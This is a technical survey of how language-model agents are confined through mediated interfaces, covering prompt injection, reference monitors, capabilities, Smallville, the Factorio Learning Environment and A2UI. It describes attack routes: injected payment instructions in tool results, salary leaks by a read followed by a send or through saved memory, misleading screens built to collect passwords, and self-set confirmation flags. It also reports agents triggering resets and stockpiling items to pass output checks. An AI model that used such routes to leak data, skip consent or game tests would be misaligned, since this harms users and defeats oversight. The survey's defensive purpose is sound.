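# Sandboxed environments for language-model agents: acting through an interface instead of on the system itself

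## What it means to put an interface between a model and a system

A language model produces text, so another program has to read that text and act on it to open a file, press a button or send an email. A language-model **agent** is a model running in a loop. The model writes an action, software performs it, the result comes back as more text, and the model writes the next action. The **harness** is the trusted program around the model that calls it, reads its output and passes the actions on.

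Designers choose how much of the machine this loop can reach. One harness may give the model a command line with access to every file and network connection that its user has. Another may accept only a few named functions, such as walking to a shop in a simulated town or adding a button to a form, while separate software determines how each one changes the simulated world or the screen. An agent's **interface** is the set of actions it can request, together with the rules for their arguments. A **mediator** receives each request and performs, changes or refuses it. A **sandbox** is an environment that limits what the code or agent inside it can read, change and reach.

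OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, is among the more permissive systems. It works across its user's files, shell, email and calendar, and it can install extensions written by strangers. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, count over 100 published vulnerabilities in it, five of them critical. They argue that its designers face a problem that operating-system designers faced decades ago. In their analogy, the model is an untrusted user, the software running the agent is the kernel (the privileged core of an operating system), and the tools are system calls, the fixed set of requests that ordinary programs use to get files and network connections from the kernel.

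### One tool call, from tokens to effect

*Code Mode*, a post by Varda and Pai for the network company Cloudflare, traces what happens when someone asks an agent about the weather in Austin, Texas. The model generates its output in tokens, which are fragments of words. To start a tool call, it generates a special token that has no textual equivalent. It then writes a short message in JSON, a plain format of names and values, giving the function `get_current_weather` and the location "Austin, TX, USA", and closes the call with a second special token. When the harness detects the closing token, it pauses the model and parses the message.

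Nothing happens outside the model until the agent program calls the weather service, which returns 93 degrees Fahrenheit and sunny. The harness places this result between another pair of special tokens and feeds it to the model, which resumes writing. Users cannot type those tokens, so the model can tell a tool's result from a user's message. Pirch and colleagues write out the same cycle as an algorithm. The runtime assembles a list of messages from the agent's instructions, its memory, the descriptions of its tools and the user's request. It runs the model on the list and appends the output. If the output is a tool call, it runs the tool and appends the result too. It repeats this cycle until the task ends or it reaches the maximum number of steps.

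A mediator belongs between parsing the model's request and making the call. At that point the request is only data, a name and some arguments, so ordinary software can compare the name with a list, check or narrow the arguments, or ask the user for consent. If the mediator refuses, the model gets an error message instead of a result and may well try something else. The mediator can also filter results before returning them to the model.

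Rules that a developer writes into the model's instructions can affect an action only by influencing the model, and later text can override them. This is why Pirch and colleagues class such rules as suggestions, not enforcement.

The weather service in this example is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer agents tools along with the documentation a model needs to use them. Authorization is handled separately. Because the protocol is standard, an agent can use a server that the agent's developers have never heard of. The Model Context Protocol overview lists a common message format at the base, and tools, resources and prompts that servers supply. The version dated 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, every request now carries its own protocol version and client details, and a server that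 keeps state between calls issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. A mediator reading the call can then at least see which stored state it refers to.

### Instructions in the data

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a traveller who asks her agent to arrange a five-day trip to Paris. The agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker controls. The tool returns flights along with an instruction to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker's account. An agent that can make payments may comply. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads.

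The special tokens around a tool's result are a weak defence here, because they mark where the text came from but the model still reads it like any other text. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, so the output of one tool can shape the arguments of the next. MCP does not solve this problem either. Zhang and colleagues observe that it deals mainly with authentication, transport and authorization, and the fraudulent payment would be a well-formed request.

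Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as completely untrusted, because they think making models resistant to such manipulation is infeasible in the foreseeable future. They base this judgement on the large amount of research on language-model security, not on a proof. A designer can treat the model as untrusted without deciding whether the forecast is right, because a mediator that protects the system from a hijacked model also protects it from a model that has made a mistake.

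### Confinement and the reference monitor

Running an untrusted program on important data is an old problem. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. Access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing on the data the customer gave it.

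The first leaks on Lampson's list are obvious ones. The service can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. Later leaks are less obvious. The service can encode the data in its bill, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can read the data from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel, because it has a proper use, and the load a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information. An agent has many legitimate channels. A web search, for example, sends its query to somebody else's computer, and the query can contain a password.

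Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson dismisses this rule as impractical and substitutes a weaker one, which lets a confined program call programs the customer trusts but requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. He also warns that a program that works unconfined may stop working once confined.

The mechanism for checking such calls comes from a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumes a malicious user who is authorized to use the system and write programs on it. Anderson proposes a **reference monitor**, which checks each reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must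 invoke it for every reference, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

The study then applies these requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on the supervisor, a privileged part of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not universal. Anderson considers the argument that the supervisor should count as part of the monitor, but points out that it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely; people had also already broken into it.

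*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, three of which recur throughout the work on agents. **Complete mediation** requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. **Least privilege** gives each program and user only the privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. **Fail-safe defaults** deny access unless it is permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets somebody in and may go unnoticed.

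Developers who endorse complete mediation can easily fail to achieve it. Pirch and colleagues note that IronClaw, a security-focused relative of OpenClaw, runs its tools inside a restricted environment when the agent calls them directly, but not when the call goes through an MCP server. MCP has had to deal with a similar gap because servers can now supply interactive panels, and a user's click on one could have triggered an action without being monitored. According to the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), every action from such a panel goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call.

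### Authority by identity and authority by capability

A mediator also needs a basis for deciding which requests to allow, usually the identity of whoever is running the program. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* shows how this can go wrong with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

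The compiler acted for two parties and could not state whose authority it was using. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, uses the term **ambient authority** for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Its example is the Unix function for opening a file. The caller gives a filename but no credentials, and whether the request succeeds depends on who is running the program.

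A **capability** is a reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. In Hardy's remedy, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, and the compiler never has to decide whether a file name is allowed. Capabilities can also help with confinement. In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, a program can pass a capability to another only if it already has access to the recipient, so a group of programs with no path to the outside cannot create one by cooperating.

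An agent with a shell under its user's account has ambient authority over everything the user owns, and it takes direction from both the user and whoever wrote the text it is reading. Some newer designs instead give the agent references to specific resources. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, for example, the model's programs can call only the functions supplied to them. This limits what an injected instruction can achieve, but the agent can still misuse the access it has, for example by sending the wrong email when it is allowed to send mail.

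### Reachable effects and forbidden effects

A little notation, which comes from none of these papers, makes the problem more exact. Let *I* be the set of functions an interface offers, each with its rules for arguments. Let *R(I)* be the set of effects that an agent can bring about through any finite sequence of permitted calls, from a given starting state. Let *F* be the set of forbidden effects. **Containment** holds when the last two have no member in common:

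*R(I) ∩ F = ∅*

A task *t* that needs a set of effects *E(t)* is expressible through the interface when *E(t) ⊆ R(I)*. The **expressiveness** of an interface is the range of tasks expressible through it.

The definition covers sequences of calls because examining single calls is not enough. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. The answer depends on O'Hara's current permissions, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. The definition does not include the model's intentions. An attacker who takes over the agent by prompt injection can choose the sequence of calls, but the definition already covers every sequence the attacker could choose.

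Now add a function *g* to the interface. Every sequence of calls that was available before is still available, since the agent can simply never call *g*. Hence *R(I) ⊆ R(I ∪ {g})*: adding a function can never shrink the set of reachable effects. It can make a new task expressible, and it can break containment, but it cannot repair containment that has already failed. (This assumes that the old functions keep their old rules. Replacing a function that sends messages anywhere with one that sends them only to colleagues does shrink the set, but that is a removal as well as an addition.)

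Containment and expressiveness often conflict because functions general enough to be useful tend to bring effects that nobody asked for. Some functions, such as a weather lookup, may well add nothing forbidden. Anderson's panel encountered this trade-off in 1972. It thought that existing machines could support a secure system for users who only queried a database, but not for users who could also write their own programs.

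An office assistant might have three functions: `read_file`, `write_note` and `send_message`. The office folder holds a price list and a file of salaries. The only forbidden effect is salary data reaching an address outside the company. We assume the company trusts whoever hosts the model.

| Functions offered | Summarise salaries in a note | Send a client a reminder | Send a client the current prices | Can salary data get out? |
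|---|---|---|---|---|
| read, write | yes | no | no | no |
| write, send | no | yes | no | no |
| read, send | no | yes | yes | yes |
| all three | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Letting an agent read a salary file is acceptable if it can't send data, because the contents go no further than the agent and its notes, and letting it send data is acceptable if it has nothing secret to send. An agent that can do both can leak the file in two calls, one to read it and one to send its contents. A mediator that checks each call separately will allow both.

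Even the second row is safe only if the agent's memory doesn't carry private data between sessions. Many agents save notes and load them into the model's context at the start of a later session. If one session can read and write, and the next starts with those notes and can send, the salaries can get out even though neither session had all three functions. This is the first leak on Lampson's list.

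Every repair has a drawback. Limiting `read_file` to the price list rules out the salary summary. Limiting `send_message` to company addresses rules out both client tasks. A mediator that records earlier calls could refuse outside messages once the agent has opened the salary file. This preserves all three tasks if they happen in separate sessions, but it also blocks a harmless reminder that comes after the summary. A finer rule would have to follow data from call to call. The CaMeL interpreter does this by tracking where data came from. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called this approach "putting strings on information" and found that systems using it were rare and incomplete. One of them, ADEPT, labelled each output file with the highest classification of anything that had gone into it.

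### What an interface permits and what a model manages

The set *R(I)* describes what an agent could do, but a real model may lack the skill to do it. Varda and Pai report that agents can handle more tools, and more complicated ones, when they write code that calls the tools than when they issue the calls one at a time. The underlying functions are the same, so the reachable effects should be much the same too, but the model uses the functions better. Varda and Pai suggest that this is perhaps because models have seen an enormous amount of real code in training but few examples of tool calls, most of them contrived. They give no measurements, and their employer sells the platform in question, so the size of the improvement remains uncertain. Still, when an agent fails at a task, it is worth checking whether the interface ruled the task out or the model used the interface badly.

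The same gap matters for safety. If an agent leaks nothing in a hundred trials, a leak may be impossible, or this model may have missed a way to leak that a better one will find. Anderson's panel made a similar point about the "tiger teams" of its day, specialists who tested computers by trying to break into them. All the known teams had succeeded, but the panel wrote that if one had failed, the only possible conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown.

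## Simulated towns and factories that models act in through a server

A simulated world divides the work among three pieces of software. A model chooses the actions. A server keeps the **world state**, the record of where everything is and what condition it is in, and updates that record when it accepts an action. A **renderer** turns a description of a world, page or screen into something a person can look at. The model can change the world only by sending requests to the server, and in the simplest designs it has no contact with the renderer.

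### A coffee machine in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) puts 25 agents in a town called Smallville, which resembles the computer game The Sims. Each agent starts with a paragraph describing its character, and a language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, then generates its behaviour. That model is several generations old, but later environments have kept the rest of the setup.

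At one time step, the model outputs that Isabella Rodriguez, a simulated character who works at the town's cafe, is making espresso for a customer. This sentence has no effect on the town until software acts on it. The software first finds where the action happens, using a tree in which the town contains buildings, buildings contain rooms, and rooms contain objects. It describes part of the tree in English ("there is a stove in the kitchen") and prompts the model to choose the area that suits the action, then a part of that area, and so on down to a single object. For Isabella, this is the coffee machine on the counter of Hobbs Cafe. A path-finding algorithm like those in video games then walks her there.

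A further query to the model returns the change in the coffee machine's state, from "off" to "brewing coffee". The server keeps a JSON record of each agent's location, its current action and the object it is using. At every time step, the server checks this record for changes, moves the agents and updates the objects. It then sends each agent a list of the people and things within a fixed visual range, and these observations go into the agent's memory.

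Phaser, a framework for browser games, draws the map and a small figure, or sprite, for each agent. Another call to the model turns Isabella's sentence into a few emojis, which appear in a speech bubble above her head. Clicking on her shows the full sentence.

The model therefore does part of the server's work by generating the effects of actions. Park and colleagues wrote no rule that making espresso starts the coffee machine. The model generates that effect, and it might generate a different one another time. The software fixes only the format of the record, in which the coffee machine has a status written as a short phrase, so a bad guess just gives Smallville's coffee machine an odd status. Users can also edit the record. When a user changes the status of Isabella's stove to "burning", she notices at the next step, turns it off and makes her breakfast again.

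Agents organized a Valentine's Day party through this interface. Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding it. After two days of game time, twelve other agents had heard about the party, and five of them came.

### Python programs for a factory

Factorio is a game in which the player starts in a landscape of ore, coal and water and builds mines, furnaces and assembly lines, with a rocket as the eventual goal. People play it with a mouse and a screen, but in *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) the model writes Python programs. The programs can call 23 game functions, ten only for observing and thirteen for acting.

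| Purpose | Functions that observe | Functions that act |
|---|---|---|
| Land and resources | `nearest`, `get_resource_patch`, `nearest_buildable` | `move_to`, `harvest_resource` |
| Machines | `get_entity`, `get_entities`, `can_place_entity` | `place_entity`, `place_entity_next_to`, `rotate_entity`, `pickup_entity` |
| Belts, pipes and power | `get_connection_amount` | `connect_entities` |
| Stored items | `inspect_inventory` | `insert_item`, `extract_item` |
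| Recipes | `get_prototype_recipe` | `set_entity_recipe`, `craft_item` |
| Research | `get_research_progress` | `set_research` |
| Time | | `sleep` |

The Factorio Learning Environment's *Environment Overview* gives a short example program. It finds the nearest iron ore, places a mining drill on it and puts a chest where the drill drops its ore. It then waits ten seconds, checks that the drill is working and prints a list of everything on the map. An interpreter runs the program line by line. Each game function sends its request through a Python client, over a network connection, to the Factorio server. A script on the server, written in the game's scripting language, Lua, carries out the request in the game engine. The result comes back as a Python object with named properties, such as the drill's position, fuel and status.

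The model receives its program's printed output and any error messages. In the example, the output shows that the drill is working with four units of coal and that the chest holds 75 pieces of ore. The model then writes the next program, which can use any variables and functions that earlier programs defined.

Hopkins and colleagues write the effect of a game function as

*exec: M × G → G′ × T*

Here *M* is the set of function calls, *G* the set of game states before the call, *G′* the set of states after it, and *T* the set of values a call can return. Storing a returned value in a variable changes the model's own collection of names but not the game. The model's notes about the factory are thus separate from the factory itself and can stop matching it.

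The environment has two settings, lab-play and open-play. Lab-play has 24 tasks, each with a target product, a fixed stock of parts and every technology already unlocked. To pass, the agent must build a factory that makes 16 items a minute, or 250 units if the product is a fluid. After each step the environment measures output for 60 seconds of game time. Open-play gives the agent a generated map, up to 5,000 steps and the instruction to build the largest factory possible. The score is the value of everything the factory has produced minus the value of what it has consumed. It comes from the game's production records, so an agent cannot raise it by claiming success.

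Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest success rate in lab-play, at 21.9%. GPT-4o reached 16.6%, DeepSeek-V3 15.1%, Gemini 2 Flash 13.0%, Llama 3.3 70B 6.3% and GPT-4o-mini 5.2%. In open-play, Claude's median score was 293,206, compared with 54,998 for Llama. Hopkins and colleagues expanded lab-play to 33 tasks for the conference version.

Later models did better. The release notes for version 0.3.0 of the Factorio Learning Environment report results for the strongest models of September 2025, and Claude ranked ahead of GPT, Gemini and Grok. For the first time, models solved tasks in the harder half of the set, where a product can depend on more than a dozen ingredients. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier averages because they count a task as solved if one of eight attempts succeeds. The models are also a year old, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models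 can do.

According to the notes, many successful agents carried materials by hand or stockpiled them in chests instead of automating the whole chain, so the test makes the agent leave its factory alone for a minute before measuring output. An agent with a large enough stockpile could still pass, and the developers suggest setting higher targets to prevent this.

### Refusals, replays and optional pictures

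A server that controls the world state can reject impossible requests. The Factorio Learning Environment's *Tools Overview* shows that an agent trying to place a drill where a chest already stands gets an error naming the drill, the position and the chest. The map stays unchanged, and the model can use those details to decide what to do next. Such errors are common even in successful lab-play runs, where 56% of steps produced one.

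The server can enforce only the rules it has. Factorio came with a full set, because its makers had to stop human players from stacking machines on top of each other. Smallville had fewer rules, so a few agents walked into shops after they closed at about five, and some entered an occupied dormitory bathroom meant for one person. Park and colleagues propose describing the room to the agents as a "one-person bathroom". This would probably help, but in Pirch and colleagues' terms it is only a suggestion. To enforce the limit, the server would need a line of code that checks whether the room is occupied.

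Because the world is stored as data, researchers can also save, restore and replay it. Park and colleagues had 100 people watch a replay of one agent's life and rank answers given in that agent's name. Some answers came from versions of the agent that lacked parts of its memory. All the versions drew on the same two recorded days, because rerunning the town for each one would have produced different histories and made comparison difficult. Factorio's map and rules are deterministic once the experimenter fixes a random seed. A request to the environment can include an earlier game state to restore, so an agent can try several continuations from the same point. But the models were sampled with some randomness, so repeating a run exactly requires replaying the recorded programs.

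The renderer is the easiest part to change. *Humanoid Agents* (2023) displayed Smallville's Lin family and their surroundings in Unity, a different game engine, with a dashboard for following the agents' condition. *Evolving Agents* (2024) describes a similar town whose designers could build and revise the environment before the artwork existed.

Hopkins and colleagues measured 125 operations a second with the game's graphical client running and 218 without it. The gain was much smaller when the calls went through the Python interpreter, from 61 to 68, because a different bottleneck limited the speed. Version 0.3.0 no longer needs the graphical client and has its own renderer, which can supply a picture of the map to models that accept images.

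*GS-Agent* (2026) applies the same division to a physics simulator. One agent controls global settings and the passage of time, others have tools for their own jobs, and drawing the current camera view is a separate tool. The simulation can therefore advance without producing an image, and an agent can request one when it needs it. A2UI applies the separation to ordinary software by having the agent describe a screen and the application draw it.

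### Missing functions and stale reports

A model cannot take an action if there is no function for it, or no way to write it that the server can parse. The original Factorio environment did not model trains, logistics robots or programmable circuit networks, all of which human players use in large factories. Hopkins and colleagues considered this acceptable for the models they tested, which rarely got that far. They also hid some technologies to avoid filling the model's context with options. To add a function, a developer must write the Python client, the Lua script and a page of instructions for the agent.

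Agents in Smallville can describe any action in English, but the server keeps only a few facts about each one. When an agent named Isabella writes in her journal, the server records that she is writing, and the browser shows the action as emojis. As Park and colleagues describe it, the record has no place for the words she writes, so no other agent could read them.

The model is also limited to what the server reports. A Smallville agent keeps its own copy of the tree of places, which goes out of date when the agent leaves an area. In Factorio, a variable holding a drill records the drill's state at the time of the query. If the drill runs out of fuel a minute later, the variable still lists it as working until the program queries the server again.

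Partial information can badly mislead a weak model. In one open-play run, GPT-4o-mini asked about stone at a particular position and got an error message that there was none there. After several failures like this, it concluded that the world had no resources and that the game had created it incorrectly. It asked for a reset, then asked 234 more times before the run ended.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the interface. Hopkins and colleagues outperformed the models in the same amount of game time, which suggests that the models were using the interface badly. But they were unsure whether a person could finish the game in a reasonable time through Python alone. The version 0.3.0 results also suggest that the problem was mostly with the models. Claude Opus 4.1 made errors in about 23% of its programs. None were Python syntax errors, and 97.7% were of a kind that the developers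 attribute to an inaccurate picture of the game.

### Where the model's program runs

A simulated world limits an agent's effects only if the code that executes the model's output is isolated. This matters a great deal in Factorio, where the interpreter runs the model's Python outside the game and only the individual function calls cross the network to the server. Smallville's server stores and looks up the model's sentences but never runs them as programs, so isolation hardly matters there.

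In Hopkins and colleagues' formal description, a program can only call game functions and store their results in variables. The agents' real programs can also use Python's standard library, which normally includes ways to read files, start other programs and open network connections, so the 23 game functions alone don't limit what an agent can do. The set of reachable effects *R(I)* includes whatever the interpreter's user account can do, unless something other than Factorio's rules prevents it.

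The Factorio Learning Environment's *Project Structure* lists Docker containers, which are isolated packages for running software, for the game servers. It also lists a module that manages variables and functions for the model's code, with "namespace isolation" among its features. A separate namespace prevents name collisions between programs, but it does not by itself stop a program from accessing the disk. The project stores the user's keys for paid model services in a settings file, so anyone who runs it on an ordinary laptop should also put the interpreter in a container or virtual machine.

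Hopkins and colleagues report that agents occasionally managed to trigger a reset of the game. A reset is harmless in a game, but it shows that agents could cause effects beyond those of the published functions. The researchers saw no direct cheating on the score, but they had put little pressure on the agents to find ways to cheat, and they warn other developers about both the Python layer and the game engine.

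Some newer systems build isolation into the environment. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* packages each environment as a container, and a training program uses HTTP to take a step in the environment, reset it, or read its state. Cloudflare's Code Mode restricts the program that the model writes.

harsooo's *FV Embodied Agent* describes a Factorio mod that gives outside programs a set of actions for controlling a character through the game's remote console. A Factorio plug-in for OpenClaw offers a similar curated interface, but it relies on an instruction to keep the agent from running arbitrary Lua. By default, the plug-in also requires confirmation before any action that changes the game. The agent should ask the user and then repeat the request with the argument `confirmed: true`. The agent sets this argument itself, so the check alone doesn't show that the user gave permission.

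## A2UI, in which the agent describes a screen and the application draws it

A2UI (Agent to User Interface) separates the agent from the renderer in ordinary applications, much as the simulated towns did. The agent sends a JSON description of a screen, and the application's renderer builds the screen from its own buttons, text fields and cards.

According to Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025), the agent doing the work often runs on another organization's computers, so it can't draw in an application directly and has to send messages. A chat application might pass a traveller's request to an airline's agent. Settling on a flight and a seat could take half a dozen messages if the agent replied only in text, but if it sent a program that drew a form, the chat application would have to run code from another organization. Google wanted a way to send interfaces that is "safe like data, but expressive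 like code". With A2UI, the agent replies with a list of components to display, which it can choose only from a **catalog** of the components that the application can draw and the functions that go with them.

### Messages, components and data

The A2UI specification (2025) recommends version 0.9.1 for production use, and version 1.0 is a release candidate. Three of the four basic messages got new names between versions 0.8 and 0.9 (A2UI, *Message Types*). A *surface* is a region of the screen that an agent fills.

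| Purpose | Version 0.8 | Versions 0.9 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start a surface | `beginRendering` | `createSurface` |
| Add or change components | `surfaceUpdate` | `updateComponents` |
| Change the data | `dataModelUpdate` | `updateDataModel` |
| Remove the surface | `deleteSurface` | `deleteSurface` |

Version 0.9 also changed the order of messages. In version 0.8, the renderer collected components and drew nothing until `beginRendering` arrived. According to A2UI's *v0.9 evolution guide*, `createSurface` comes first in the new version and names the catalog, and the renderer starts drawing as soon as it has a component with the identifier `root`.

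The model sends components as a flat list. Each has an identifier, and a container such as a column lists its children's identifiers instead of enclosing their definitions. The model can therefore send components in any order and later change one by resending only that component. The renderer stores components by identifier and shows placeholders for any that have not arrived.

The contents of the screen are stored in a separate **data model**, a JSON object that components refer to by path. If a fare changes, the agent can send the new number without describing the screen again. Text fields and other inputs also write to this object, so it holds whatever the user has typed or selected.

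### Rebooking a delayed flight

A2UI's website gives the example of a traveller whose flight is late and who wants the next nonstop with an aisle seat. In version 1.0, the messages below would produce a simple form for this request. (They omit the version number that every message carries.)

```json
{"createSurface": {"surfaceId": "rebook", "catalogId": "travel_catalog"}}

{"updateComponents": {"surfaceId": "rebook", "components": [
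  {"id": "root", "component": "Column",
   "children": ["flight", "seat", "confirm"]},
  {"id": "flight", "component": "Text", "text": {"@path": "/flight"}},
  {"id": "seat", "component": "ChoicePicker",
   "variant": "mutuallyExclusive",
   "options": [{"label": "Aisle", "value": "aisle"},
               {"label": "Window", "value": "window"}],
   "value": {"@path": "/seat"}},
  {"id": "confirm", "component": "Button", "child": "confirm_label",
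   "action": {"event": {"name": "rebook",
     "context": {"flight": "UA418", "seat": {"@path": "/seat"}}}}},
  {"id": "confirm_label", "component": "Text", "text": "Rebook me"}
]}}

{"updateDataModel": {"surfaceId": "rebook", "value": {
  "flight": "UA 418, SFO to JFK, departs 6:45 PM", "seat": ["aisle"]}}}
```

The renderer reads the first message and creates an empty surface tied to the travel catalog. It stores the five components from the second message, finds `root` and looks up its children. For each component, it uses the widget that the application's developers paired with that type, so `Button` might become a React component in a browser or a SwiftUI view on an iPhone. The third message fills in the data. The traveller now sees the flight, a choice between aisle and window with aisle already selected, and a button labelled "Rebook me".

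Suppose the traveller switches to a window seat. The renderer changes `/seat` in its local data and sends nothing. When the traveller clicks the button, the renderer looks up the path in the button's `context` and sends the agent the result:

```json
{"action": {"name": "rebook", "surfaceId": "rebook",
  "sourceComponentId": "confirm", "timestamp": "2026-10-07T16:20:00Z",
  "context": {"flight": "UA418", "seat": ["window"]}}}
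```

The `context` keeps this message small, because the button doesn't have to send every answer in a longer form. `sendDataModel` is false by default, but if the agent sets it to true when it creates the surface, the renderer attaches the surface's whole data model to every message it sends back.

The booking hasn't changed yet. The agent has to change it with a tool outside A2UI, and it could have used that tool without waiting for a click. The airline's booking service therefore needs its own evidence of consent. In version 1.0, a click message can carry a signature or an authorization token from the application. This is better evidence than the Factorio plug-in's `confirmed: true`, which the agent sets itself. Still, a signed click only proves that somebody pressed the button, and the agent could have given the button a misleading label.

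### A component that the catalog lacks

A better form might show a map of the cabin. If the agent asks for a `SeatMap` component and the catalog has none, the renderer has no code to draw it. The agent's software may catch the mistake first, because the development kits described in A2UI's *Catalogs* check the model's messages before sending them. Otherwise, the renderer returns an error with the code `VALIDATION_FAILED`, the location of the faulty field and a one-sentence explanation. The harness can pass this error to the model, which might replace the map with a `ChoicePicker` that lists seat numbers. Meanwhile, the renderer draws as much of the rest of the screen as it can.

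The agent can't get around this by sending its own definition of `SeatMap`, because messages can carry catalog definitions only from the renderer to the agent.

A catalog can also include written instructions, such as a request to place flight cards inside a column. The agent's software adds these to the model's prompt, where they are only suggestions. The catalog can also list the flight card's allowed parents, so that the renderer reports an error if the card appears anywhere else.

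Version 1.0 also lets the agent call some functions in the application, such as one that saves a boarding pass. The agent can call a function only if the function's catalog entry allows it, which is a fail-safe default of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The call runs with an empty data model, so it can't read what the user has typed into a form. The agent can't use these calls for functions that need a real click from the user, such as opening a web address.

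A2UI is less strict about functions inside a screen description. If a text field's validation rule names a function that the application does not have, the renderer treats it as the agent's function and sends the call to the agent. An airline could use this to check a booking code before the traveller submits the form. This behaviour also appears to let a field's contents reach the agent without a click, which weakens the general rule that typed text stays in the application until the user acts.

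### Fixed widgets, composed screens and iframes

For the same rebooking request, the developers could build a fixed widget, a single card where the agent fills in the flight number and the fare. The agent can't ask about a wheelchair or a dog unless the developers planned for that. With a catalog, it can add a checkbox and a text field for these questions. With generated HTML and JavaScript, it can draw a cabin map that nobody built in advance.

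Applications usually confine such code in an **iframe**, a web page embedded in another page. With suitable sandbox settings, the browser stops scripts in the iframe from reading the surrounding page or using its login. MCP Apps, the extension to the Model Context Protocol that lets servers supply interactive panels, uses sandboxed iframes. According to Google, a tool returns a reference to HTML, which developers have typically written beforehand, and the host application displays the page in the iframe. A sandboxed iframe can also confine code that a model has just written.

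| Approach | What it can display | What the application must isolate or check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed widget | One layout with different values | The values |
| Screen composed from a catalog | Any permitted arrangement of approved components | The messages, the addresses of images and links, and the code behind each custom component |
| HTML and JavaScript in an iframe | Almost anything a web page can, within its frame | The running code, including its access to the surrounding page, the network and the host's functions |

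Google objects that iframes are heavy, rarely match the application's own style and make security boundaries more complicated. But developers can combine the approaches by running an A2UI surface inside an MCP App, or by including a component that contains an iframe in a catalog.

An A2UI surface lasts until the agent deletes it, and the agent can keep updating it after the user clicks something. *Software as Content* (2026) claims that both A2UI and MCP Apps tie an interface to a single turn of the conversation, so it can't accumulate state over a longer task. This seems too strong for A2UI, though an application may still show a new surface in every turn.

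### Whether the format is expressive like code

The claim that A2UI is "expressive like code" is not literally true. The basic catalog has 18 components, including rows, cards, sliders and date pickers. Its 14 functions can format a price, check an email address or combine conditions with *and*, *or* and *not*. A template can repeat a component for every item in a list. But no function adds two numbers, and no component lets the agent draw a shape. To show a new total, the agent has to wait for an event, calculate the total itself and send the result as data.

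*ABRA* (2026) makes a related criticism, that richer interactions often need extra components or application logic. A2UI's developers give the example of a Google Maps toolkit that adds a map and a place card to the basic catalog, so an agent can show a route next to ordinary text and buttons. Somebody first had to write both components for the web, Android and iOS. Google concedes part of the point when it describes A2UI as giving the application more control over styling and the agent less.

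The restriction may make the results more reliable. *Portal UX Agent* (2025) compares a system that builds web portals from vetted components and templates with a model that writes code freely. The model writing code freely tended to hallucinate more and was harder to control. In part of the evaluation, a language model judged the results against a rubric, which is weaker evidence than a test with people using the portals.

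### Misleading screens made from approved parts

The agent's messages are "safe like data" in one respect. They contain no program, so the application never has to run the agent's code. This safety depends on how developers write the components. A carelessly written component could insert the agent's text into a page as HTML, and the browser would then run any script in it.

Some components also contact outside servers without running any code. When an application loads a picture for an `Image` component, it sends a request to the server hosting the picture, and the picture's address can carry private data to whoever runs that server, as a search query can. The application can limit this by loading pictures only from an allowlist of servers.

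Deception is harder to prevent than code execution. A catalog can achieve containment if the only forbidden effect in *F* is running the agent's code in the application. If *F* also includes persuading the user to type a password into the agent's form, containment fails for any catalog with free text and a text field, because the agent can label an ordinary text field with a request for the password.

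In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) tested whether software could detect misleading screens before the renderer drew them. They generated 3,000 harmless screen descriptions for five kinds of application, including booking and shopping, and created another 1,000 malicious ones by altering harmless descriptions. All 4,000 passed the format checks. Some attacks added password and card fields to an ordinary form. Others gave a label such as "View invoice" to a button that deleted an account, connected a display to internal records, moved an approval ahead of the information it depended on, or wrapped the screen in extra layers of containers.

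The detectors used 18 numerical features of each description, such as its depth, the number of sensitive words and the number of harmless labels on risky actions. Uddin and Hajira tested the detectors on 800 descriptions held back from training.

| Detector | Malicious screens caught, out of 200 | Harmless screens flagged, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (decision trees trained on labelled attacks) | 148 | 3 |
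| Autoencoder (a network trained only on harmless screens) | 147 | 39 |
| Isolation forest (looks for outliers, needs no labels) | 87 | 28 |

The best detector missed 52 of the 200 attacks. Misleading buttons were the hardest to catch, because the attack changed only one or two labels. The detectors would probably do worse against real attacks, because all the data was synthetic and the training and test examples came from the same generator. One feature looked for words such as "ssn" and "secret" in the data connections. The synthetic attacks used sources with names like `internal.user_ssn`, but a real attacker could avoid those words.

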